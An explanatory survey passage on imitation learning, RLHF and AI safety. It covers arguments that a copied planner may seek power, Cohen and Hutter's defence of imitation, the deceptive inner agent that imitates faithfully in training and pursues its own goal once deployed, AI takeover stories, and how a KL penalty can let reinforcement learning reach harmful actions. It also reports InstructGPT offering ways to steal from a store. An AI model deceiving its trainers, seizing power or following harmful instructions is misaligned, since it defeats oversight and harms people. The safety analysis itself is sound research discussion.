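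### Meeting halfway, or maximising a score

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed a partial fix, having the person perform the task in a way that is easy to copy. A second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell the person's attempts from the machine's. The machine tries to pass as the person, and the person tries to pass as the machine while still always completing the task. In the block example, the person could learn to take ten seconds, so the demonstrations would include the slow stack.

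The method can teach only what both parties can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the method cannot teach the machine to move, although both can. The person also has to do a lot of work to understand what distinguishes their behavior from the machine's, perhaps through trial and error or with help from other AI systems. In practice, as Christiano notes in Arbital's comparison with Abbeel and Ng, researchers do something similar informally by choosing tasks that current systems can do, using methods those systems can imitate.

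The more obvious response is to go back to maximising a score. The score can apply to outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where the program infers that the person wants a finished stack, or to actions, with a person rating how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either kind of score could rank a slow stack above a collapse. Christiano considered this response sensible and the only one that researchers really understood at the time, but it gives up the copycat's main advantage, because the machine is again searching for whatever scores well, including things the person would never do. RLHF resembles the version that rates actions.

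### Krueger's argument about copying a planner

The robot that always fails is useless but harmless. David Krueger raised a more dangerous possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model that is biased toward simple explanations and learns to copy human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the process that produces them, which involves planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the model may contain a planner whose goals or limits differ from the person's. Such a planner could seek power or resources to achieve its goals.

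In Krueger's example, the person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or has a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter, and the model infers a version of the person without that limit. Suppose the person plans 30 days ahead and every recorded task ends within a week. A planner with a 30-day limit and a planner with no limit might choose the same actions throughout the recordings. The planner with no limit is simpler to describe because its description doesn't require the number 30. The difference would appear only when the model took on a longer task.

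Krueger listed several reasons why the danger might be smaller than this suggests. The model may lack context that the person has, and so arrive at a very different solution from human planning. Mistakes in copying may be fairly harmless if the approximation is good enough. Developers could also restrict the model to solutions that don't involve planning. The first and last reasons are only partly reassuring, because a different solution is not necessarily safer, and a model that cannot plan will copy people poorly at tasks that require planning. Krueger remained very uncertain about how much the problem mattered.

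In the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, one reader suggested that training could include a program that distinguishes the copy from the person. Nobody in the recordings violently takes over the laboratory, the reader reasoned, so the program should easily recognise an attempt by the copy to do so. Krueger replied that it wasn't realistic to expect a copy that an ideal judge couldn't tell from a person, at least in systems built in the coming decades. Much of the later debate is about what an imperfect copy would do, since a near-perfect copy of a decent person is safe almost by definition.

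### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

The fullest defence of imitation came a decade after Christiano's posts. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitation learner should imitate humans well, so it would very likely neither take control nor let everyone die.

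The first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has taken control of humanity partly because nobody has been able to, so the recordings don't show what people would do if they could. The argument relies more on the claim that few people would choose extinction, which seems right. But that claim doesn't rule out lesser harms, including the kind that human rulers have often done. The conclusion also assumes that an "advanced" machine is one that copies people accurately, even in situations very different from those in its training data.

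Cohen and Hutter then restate and answer six arguments for the opposite view. They restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "do this task as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this task as a human would". A model that learnt the simpler rule would be dangerous, because the best possible way to do almost anything might involve taking over the world to make sure of success. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human behaves like that in any context. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working hard, but is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to protect the paper.

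They also consider the case where human behaviour happens to be the best possible in a few contexts. A predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and the rule that people act like people everywhere is simpler than the rule that they usually act like people but plan perfectly in a few contexts.

This reply answers the extreme version of Krueger's argument well. It works less well against a planner with ordinary human abilities and a slightly wrong goal. Seizing power is rarely a sensible plan for someone with ordinary abilities, so this planner's behavior might look much like the human recordings. The reply also describes only the expected end result of training. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and it could imitate humans poorly in the meantime.

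### Could a predictor contain an agent of its own?

Several of the other arguments involve a part of the predictor that pursues its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008 that very accurate prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and that these choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. He argued that the part making these choices would try to gain complete control over humanity, because such control makes most goals easier to achieve.

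Cohen and Hutter answer by considering what that part would believe about the effects of its choices. So far, every choice has affected only a calculation inside a computer, which ends when it produces a prediction. The simplest belief that fits this experience is that choices have no other effects. The part may know a great deal about the Earth, because it predicts people who live there. But to see its choices as a way to change the Earth, it would also need an account of how a value in one computer's memory alters the world outside, and it has never observed such an effect.

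They argue that even a model of the Earth good enough to include the computer would cover only the choices the part actually makes. An agent must also compare choices it could make but doesn't, and working out their effects requires adding to the model.

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a machine that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability, which might then arrive at control over humans as the best means. According to Cohen and Hutter, this confuses making a plan with carrying it out. A planning routine given the goal of manufacturing computers and access to email and a bank account could return a list of messages and payments, but nothing happens until something sends them. The routine also only has to reproduce human planning, which is often a bit lazy, so it doesn't need to produce a plan that exploits every resource in the universe.

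Language models now often have tools that send real messages, so the gap between plan and action is smaller than it was. The reply can still hold for a pure imitator, because such a model takes the action it predicts a person would take. The reply fails if later training makes the model use its planning ability to choose outputs for some other purpose, such as getting results.

The best-known argument of this kind is that an agent inside the model might deceive its trainers. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The agent would copy people faithfully during training so that training won't change it, then pursue its own goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and that its examples involved reinforcement learning.

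They first reply that the agent would have to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training can alter it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. In supervised training, the model's output doesn't change the next example, so the model has no direct experience of affecting anything.

Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the deceptive agent. To imitate people well, some part of the network must predict what a person would do. During training, the only useful thing the deceptive agent does is approve that prediction, and in their words, "A rock could do that." Each update should therefore tend to replace the agent with something that always approves, or repurpose its parameters for something more useful.

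Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive because it depends on the network's design. The argument is harder to make if the agent and the imitating part share parameters. This is relevant to current language models, which apply the same parameters at every token. The first reply also has a gap, because a model can learn about training and deployment by reading about them. But neither side has an experiment that settles whether the model would apply that knowledge to its own choices.

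### Demons and stories about AI

Christiano's own contribution to the six, a much stranger argument from 2016, starts from the premise that an ideal predictor should consider every possible explanation of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in some simulated world are broadcasting the data. They would reproduce human behaviour accurately for a while, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that leads to the construction of an AI that serves them. If the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, it will output the mistake. Christiano thinks only that the argument might apply to real systems.

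Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are an unnecessary complication. If the beings choose what to broadcast from a range of important and exploitable worlds, a simpler explanation leaves them out and draws the data directly from the same range. The beings also have no advantage in picking out the exact place on Earth where the data was recorded. And if their involvement did make the explanation simpler, we should suspect that something similar was behind our own experiences.

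The reply assumes that the range of important worlds has a shorter description without the beings than with them. This is plausible but hard to check, since the beings' own reasoning might be a short way of specifying that range. The dispute is mostly about ideal predictors, which compare every possible explanation. A neural network instead adjusts a fixed set of parameters, so neither side's argument transfers easily to a real language model.

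The remaining argument, which is easier to test, comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, who thought the scenario plausible but unlikely. In it, a model that copies human text infers that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story as expected, by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen unless someone deliberately set up such a story. Even then, the model would be copying a human author, who could describe a takeover in a novel but wouldn't know how to carry one out, even with their keyboard connected to the internet.

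Developers of chat assistants routinely tell the model that it is an AI, so that part of the set-up is normal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, what the model has read about AI could affect how it plays the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

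These results support the first half of the story argument, that a model can take on the behaviour it associates with AI characters. They don't show that it could carry out a takeover, which depends on whether copying people limits a model to human abilities. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to expect pure imitation to go beyond the people it copies. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are less sure, because a model learns from almost everything people have written rather than from one person. They add that a model can use search programs and other tools, and that millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can. Even if each copy behaved like a human, the group might do things that no human organisation could. So even if human authors couldn't write a working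 takeover plan, that offers less protection than it first appears.

### When reinforcement learning follows the copying

Some premises of the argument for safety hold fairly well for a model whose only fine-tuning was supervised training on demonstrations. The loss measures only how closely the model matches what people wrote, and the model's outputs don't affect the next training example. The premise that the model copies people accurately is more doubtful. It is most plausible where the demonstrations have good coverage, but the dangerous cases are likely to be unusual.

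Developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, and several premises no longer hold. This training rewards the model for its results, so actions that no person would take can become more probable. In tasks with several steps, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, so learning how its actions change the world can increase its reward. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to such systems. They think agents trained to plan competently over the long term could be an extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators.

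Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer, more intensive training will make them less like human characters. Learning after deployment raises a similar issue. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that a model's real understanding has to be in its parameters, and that notes in its context window can't replace it. If he is right, a model that keeps learning as people do will need a way to update its parameters, and a safety case based on imitation would have to cover those updates too.

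Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why the usual KL penalty may fail to preserve the safety of the copy. The direction of the divergence matters again. Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, but the copy gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the copy is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the copy seems excellent. But reinforcement learning can make the harmful action certain with a penalty of only ln 100, or about 4.6, if the penalty is measured from the copy. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured from the person.

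A careful imitator is likely to leave this kind of opening, because in a situation it has never seen, it has too little evidence to rule out many actions that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to shorter ones. After any simple event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. The bound on the policy's KL divergence from the imitator depends on how briefly the event and the reward can be described, and on one more technical quantity, but not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only because the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

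They also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, the base model played the student, and a separate program rewarded the teacher for positive feeling in the student's replies. Over the 256-token conversation, the policy's design kept its total KL divergence from the base model below a limit of either 10 or 20. With the limit at 20, the teacher learnt to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because once the pattern was established, the base model gave further silence a high probability. With the limit at 10, the teacher also moved towards silence, but with less success.

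With a divergence of 10, a policy can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The policy was therefore probably further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the trained one 85% of the time at the lower divergence limit and 89% at the higher. The experiment shows that a penalty for diverging from an imitative model can permit behaviour that the imitated people would rarely, if ever, show. However, the silence was not catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple.

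Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because only the actions that maximise the flawed reward would then become more probable, even if the copy is perfect.

One suggested remedy is an imitator that asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives "reply" and "wait" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator replies with probability 0.5 and waits with probability 0.3. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the person what to do. If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. A KL penalty measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured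 from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the result, also presents it as a limit on what a hidden agent inside an imitator could accomplish, because the imitator asks for help when its models disagree. Like DAgger, the method needs an expert to stay available to answer. The exact version cannot be computed, and when the 2024 paper appeared, no leading language model used a practical approximation.

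## Fine-tuning language models on human demonstrations, 2019 to 2022

Starting in 2019, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned language models with human feedback, first to continue text in a chosen style and then to write summaries. OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send prompts to a model, but GPT-3 often produced text they didn't want. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers published two attempts to train GPT-3 on demonstrations covering a much wider range of prompts than the earlier work. The first used 80 written answers and the second about 13,000.

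### Eighty answers about sensitive subjects

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison tested whether a small set of demonstrations could give GPT-3 a chosen set of values (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). The method came out of work for a customer who needed the model to be respectful, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

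Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down a position on each. On health, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless a view undermines human rights or the law. The other topics were abuse and violence, injustice, relationships, sexual activity and terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison based the positions largely on American and international human rights law and did not claim that they were valid everywhere.

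Solaiman and Dennison next wrote questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. The first 70 questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. One was about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. They then looked for topics on which the model still did badly and added ten questions about those, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", with an outline of the desired answer for the writer to follow. The procedure allows any number of such rounds, but they completed only one. Like DAgger, the procedure uses the learner's failures to choose new examples. It adds whole questions, whereas DAgger collects corrections for the states a learner reaches partway through a task.

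The researchers settled on 70 examples after trial runs on the largest GPT-3 model, in which punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60. The quality of the writing also mattered. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the model's output was no better than those amateur samples and seemed more biased. This is expected of behavioural cloning, because its loss does not measure quality.

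The finished dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of pretraining data. Training used each example twice.

### What the eighty answers changed

Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, with a similar spread of lengths, to test whether fine-tuning on any well-written text would make a model more polite. They compared the original, control and values-trained versions of GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

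The test had 40 new questions, five on each topic, and each model answered every question three times. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for agreement with the chosen position. Solaiman and Dennison assigned three raters to each answer so that one could break a tie. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Topic | Original GPT-3 | Trained on the 80 answers | Gain |
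|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers in fairly obvious ways. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers were still bad. When a child's question described abuse by a teacher, it called the abuse grooming and suggested telling the police, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice.

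The gains were uneven, perhaps partly because the training answers covered some topics better than others. The paper prints five of the ten targeted training answers. Two are about beauty and likeability, the topic with the largest gain, and none is about sex or terrorism, though the other five might show a different pattern. The model did more than repeat its training answers, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was drawing on text in its pretraining data that already showed the desired behaviour. They add that, in theory, the method could instil nearly any position, so it offers no protection against a bad choice of values.

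The effect of fine-tuning grew with model size. Larger fine-tuned models received higher ratings. The original models' answers became more toxic with size, as measured by an automatic scorer, so fine-tuning reduced toxicity most in the largest model. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that larger models will need fewer examples for the same change in behaviour, but this is an extrapolation, since they varied the number of examples only for the largest model.

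The control models scored between the other two versions on toxicity, so good writing explains only some of the improvement. However, the 80 demonstrations and the whole test were in question-and-answer form, and the control passages were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer questions in a measured, encyclopedic tone, regardless of the values the answers express. A control set of neutral questions and answers would have helped separate the effect of learning this style from the effect of the values.

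The training did little damage to other abilities. On 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language, the largest fine-tuned model beat the original on 6 and did worse on 12, usually by less than one percentage point. The largest loss was about two points, on adding six-digit numbers.

### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

PALMS dealt with how a model should answer sensitive questions. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, an attempt to make GPT-3 follow instructions of almost any kind. They needed a large and varied supply of instructions, but GPT-3's users seldom wrote any. Someone who wanted names for a baby might instead type "Baby name ideas for a boy", add the first two names as a numbered list, and let the model continue it.

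OpenAI asked contractors to invent the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, chosen for variety. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of a tweet followed by tweets and their correct labels. A third group was based on the uses people described when they applied for access to the API. To keep the applications confidential, a separate worker first turned them into vague descriptions.

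OpenAI trained the first Instruct model on these prompts and the contractors' answers, and released it in January 2021. People then sent it real instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from any one user or organisation, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also split the data by customer, so that the test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training.

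Developers released a first model to learn what people would ask it, and this improved the coverage of prompts. But contractors always wrote answers from the beginning, so the demonstrations never showed how to recover from the model's own mistakes, such as a poor first sentence.

The demonstration dataset had 12,725 training prompts, usually rounded to 13,000. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them and customers wrote only 1,430. These figures overstate the variety of the prompts, because one instruction with several worked examples could produce several training prompts, each showing a different selection of the examples. The answers were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

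### Forty contractors and other people's intentions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates by measuring how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several outputs. Candidates also said which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7. OpenAI used approximate pass marks of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

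Nineteen of the contractors later answered an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model reflects the contractors' preferences and those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who wrote the prompts.

Contractors had to infer what the user wanted from each prompt. A user might ask directly for a story about a wise frog, give two frog stories and expect a third, or write the opening of a story and expect the rest. OpenAI told contractors to do their best in each case, to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and to consider implicit expectations such as truthfulness. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The models were therefore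 evaluated by a somewhat different standard from the one used to write the demonstrations.

The contractors had only the text of each prompt and did not know who had written it or where the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's real intention could differ from the one a labeller inferred. One of their illustrative prompts reads, in full, "start with where". Labellers marked between 5% and 8% of prompts as ambiguous, depending on the dataset, but this counts only the cases in which they noticed a problem. They agreed about 73% of the time when comparing outputs, but two people can misread a prompt in the same way. The demonstrations therefore trained GPT-3 to do what a contractor thought a stranger wanted, and the evaluation, which also relied on contractors, could not measure how far that was from what the stranger did want.

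### Why sixteen passes worked better than one

An epoch is one pass through the training data. After each epoch, researchers usually compute the loss on a validation set of examples kept out of training. If this loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, they normally stop training, because the model is overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

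InstructGPT's validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They offer little explanation for this, though the definition of the loss suggests one.

Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers, and contractors choose each of them 10% of the time. Model A gives each good answer a probability of 5% and spends the other 50% on bad answers. Model B has settled on one of the good answers, which it gives 90% of the time. It gives each of the other nine a probability of 1% and produces a bad answer in the remaining 1% of cases. The average loss on new demonstrations is then:

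model A: −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

model B: 0.1 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 4.16

Model A has the lower loss, although half its answers are bad. Model B gives a good answer 99% of the time, but its loss is high whenever a contractor chose one of the nine answers to which it assigns very little probability. A user who sees one answer at a time would much prefer model B. Extra epochs probably had a similar effect on GPT-3, making it assign more probability to one acceptable way of answering and less to bad answers.

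The validation loss measures how well a model predicts one contractor's exact words. It is a reasonable guide early in training, when the model has yet to learn that it should answer at all. But many wordings can satisfy the same intention, and an answer can match nearly every token of the demonstration yet fail because one date is wrong. Once the model answers most prompts sensibly, a lower loss may not mean that its answers serve users better.

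Ouyang and colleagues chose their final demonstration-trained models by reward model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model was trained on human comparisons, so those comparisons influenced which version the researchers kept, even though the models themselves learnt only from demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to InstructGPT

The full recipe added two more stages. In the first, contractors ranked outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. In the second, they applied reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). This second stage started from a version trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in, rather than from the 16-epoch model.

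Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Reinforcement learning took 60, and GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640, so the demonstration stage used little more than a thousandth of the computation of pretraining.

### How the models ranked

Labellers compared how the models, including versions with 175 billion parameters, answered prompts from new customers. The original GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a carefully chosen prefix, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find. The model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best.

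| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with the chosen prefix | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | 73.4% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

The second and third rows show that InstructGPT beat the prefixed model and the demonstration-trained model by about the same amount, given the margins of error. If training on demonstrations had been much better than a good prefix, InstructGPT should have beaten the prefixed model by a clearly wider margin. Ouyang and colleagues rank the demonstration-trained model higher, based on direct comparisons, but these percentages suggest that its lead over a well-prompted GPT-3 was modest. The main advantage for customers may have been that they no longer had to find the prefix.

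Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so training mattered more than model size in this comparison.

The test had two possible sources of bias. The prompts came from people using earlier Instruct models, which put the original GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and many of the judges had also produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both and found similar results on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and much the same preferences among a separate group of labellers who had contributed no training data.

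### A million public examples

FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language-processing datasets, such as questions with known answers, to which researchers added written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. From each run, they kept the version that scored best on their reward model, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples.

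The resulting FLAN and T0 models beat the original GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the chosen prefix. But FLAN won only 29.8% of comparisons against the demonstration-trained model, and T0 won 26.8%. The contractors' dataset was about seventy times smaller than the FLAN or T0 dataset.

More examples would probably not have closed the gap, at least for FLAN, whose reward score stopped rising after the first 400,000. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is good evidence that coverage can matter more than quantity, although the comparison somewhat favoured OpenAI, which had collected its demonstrations with its own customers in mind and used those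 customers' prompts in the test. The ranking might well have been different on a test of classification.

### Truthfulness and lost skills

Overall preference ratings do not capture some differences between training on demonstrations and the later reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular myths. In a question-and-answer format, the largest original GPT-3 gave true answers 28% of the time, the demonstration-trained model 52% and InstructGPT 71%. When answers also had to be informative, the scores were 25%, 27% and 69%. Training on demonstrations therefore increased true answers, but nearly all of the increase came from uninformative ones.

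Similarly, the demonstration-trained model was the least toxic of those that labellers rated, but they also found its continuations the least coherent and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it gave very short or degenerate responses. A model trained on answers of 18 tokens could plausibly have learnt to be brief even where that was unhelpful.

Training on demonstrations also affected skills the models already had. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after this training. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, the original model scored 35.3 and the demonstration-trained model 35.9. The trained model had apparently kept the ability but needed examples to use it. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several tests, and the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in more pretraining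 text.

InstructGPT still followed harmful instructions in most cases. When asked for ways to steal from a grocery store, it offered several. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data.

### What the public Instruct models learnt from

Most of the early Instruct models on OpenAI's API were not trained with RLHF, the method that the InstructGPT paper made famous, though many people assumed they were. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement of the results, OpenAI mentioned that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". It later gave details in a "Model index for researchers". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) both summarise this index.

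| Public model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| First Instruct model, January 2021 | Supervised, on demonstrations only |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with reward models |

OpenAI called the method in the middle two rows FeedME. Labellers rated the overall quality of outputs from existing models, and OpenAI added those that scored 7 out of 7 to the human demonstrations for the model to imitate. The loss is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss, but people contribute judgement as well as writing, so the model can learn from a good answer that no contractor would have thought of. However, the method discards most of the information in the ratings. Outputs that scored 6 are left out along with those that scored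 1, and the model doesn't learn what was wrong with either.

The mix-up affected research. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, withdrew the explanation that RLHF had caused strange habits in text-davinci-002, such as a strong preference for particular answers. That explanation had gone uncorrected through months of discussion. RLHF may still have contributed, though. In the discussion of the post, a reader relayed Jan Leike's statement that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits, but OpenAI did not say how it had trained them. Comparing the public models doesn't settle the question either, since text-davinci-002 also started from a different base model, one trained on large amounts of code.

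These models are now outdated, but training in 2025 and 2026 still includes a stage of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Reinforcement learning usually follows this stage.

### Learning Minecraft from video

OpenAI also tried combining large-scale imitation with later fine-tuning in a domain other than text. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues published Video PreTraining, a method for learning to play the building game Minecraft. The internet has an enormous number of videos of people playing it, but these demonstrations show only the states on the screen and not the actions, which are the player's key presses and mouse movements.

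Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They then trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than choosing the next one, because the later frames show the action's effect. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred, and behavioural cloning on this data produced a policy that could cut down trees and build a crafting table.

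The cloned policy did not make diamond tools, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for collecting the items needed to make the tools, and it then succeeded. The same reinforcement learning made almost no progress when it started from a network that had not been trained on human demonstrations, because random key presses hardly ever earned a reward.

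## Testing demonstrations against human comparisons, 2020 to 2022

Baker and colleagues could reward their Minecraft program for the items it collected because the game tracks them in an inventory. No similar count exists for good summaries or clear explanations, so a developer who wants a model to do more than copy demonstrations needs people to judge its outputs. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much those judgements add to demonstrations, and on which tasks.

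### What a comparison adds

A demonstration gives the model one answer to make more probable, but no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the behavioural cloning loss therefore doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, since both are tokens the expert didn't write. The loss also rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

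A comparison includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one, so training can make the rejected answer's faults less probable. Many comparisons together place answers on a scale, so a model can learn that a dull summary is better than a false one. The model can also write both answers itself. DAgger gained a lot from asking experts about situations the learner had reached, but the experts had to supply the right action each time, whereas someone comparing two summaries only has to pick one.

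In other respects, a comparison provides much less information than a demonstration. Choosing between two answers provides at most one bit, and if both are bad, the comparison contains no example of a good answer.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 123,000 posts with such summaries, more than half from a forum about relationships. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters to predict the summary from the post.

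In one test post, a worker had forgotten to give one employer the schedule from a second job, so had no shifts that week. The supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote a fluent summary but wrongly said the worker had "been scheduled for the wrong week". It scored 3 out of 7. The worker's own summary scored 6, and a summary from a model trained on comparisons scored 5.

To build that second model, the researchers showed paid labellers pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current model, the supervised model and the original Reddit posters. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss once the reader knows the story. They then read the post and chose the better summary. The researchers trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the supervised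 model further to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to those written by the Reddit posters themselves 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model reached about 70%, but it also wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to like. Adjusting for length lowered its score to about 65%. Length explained about a third of this model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

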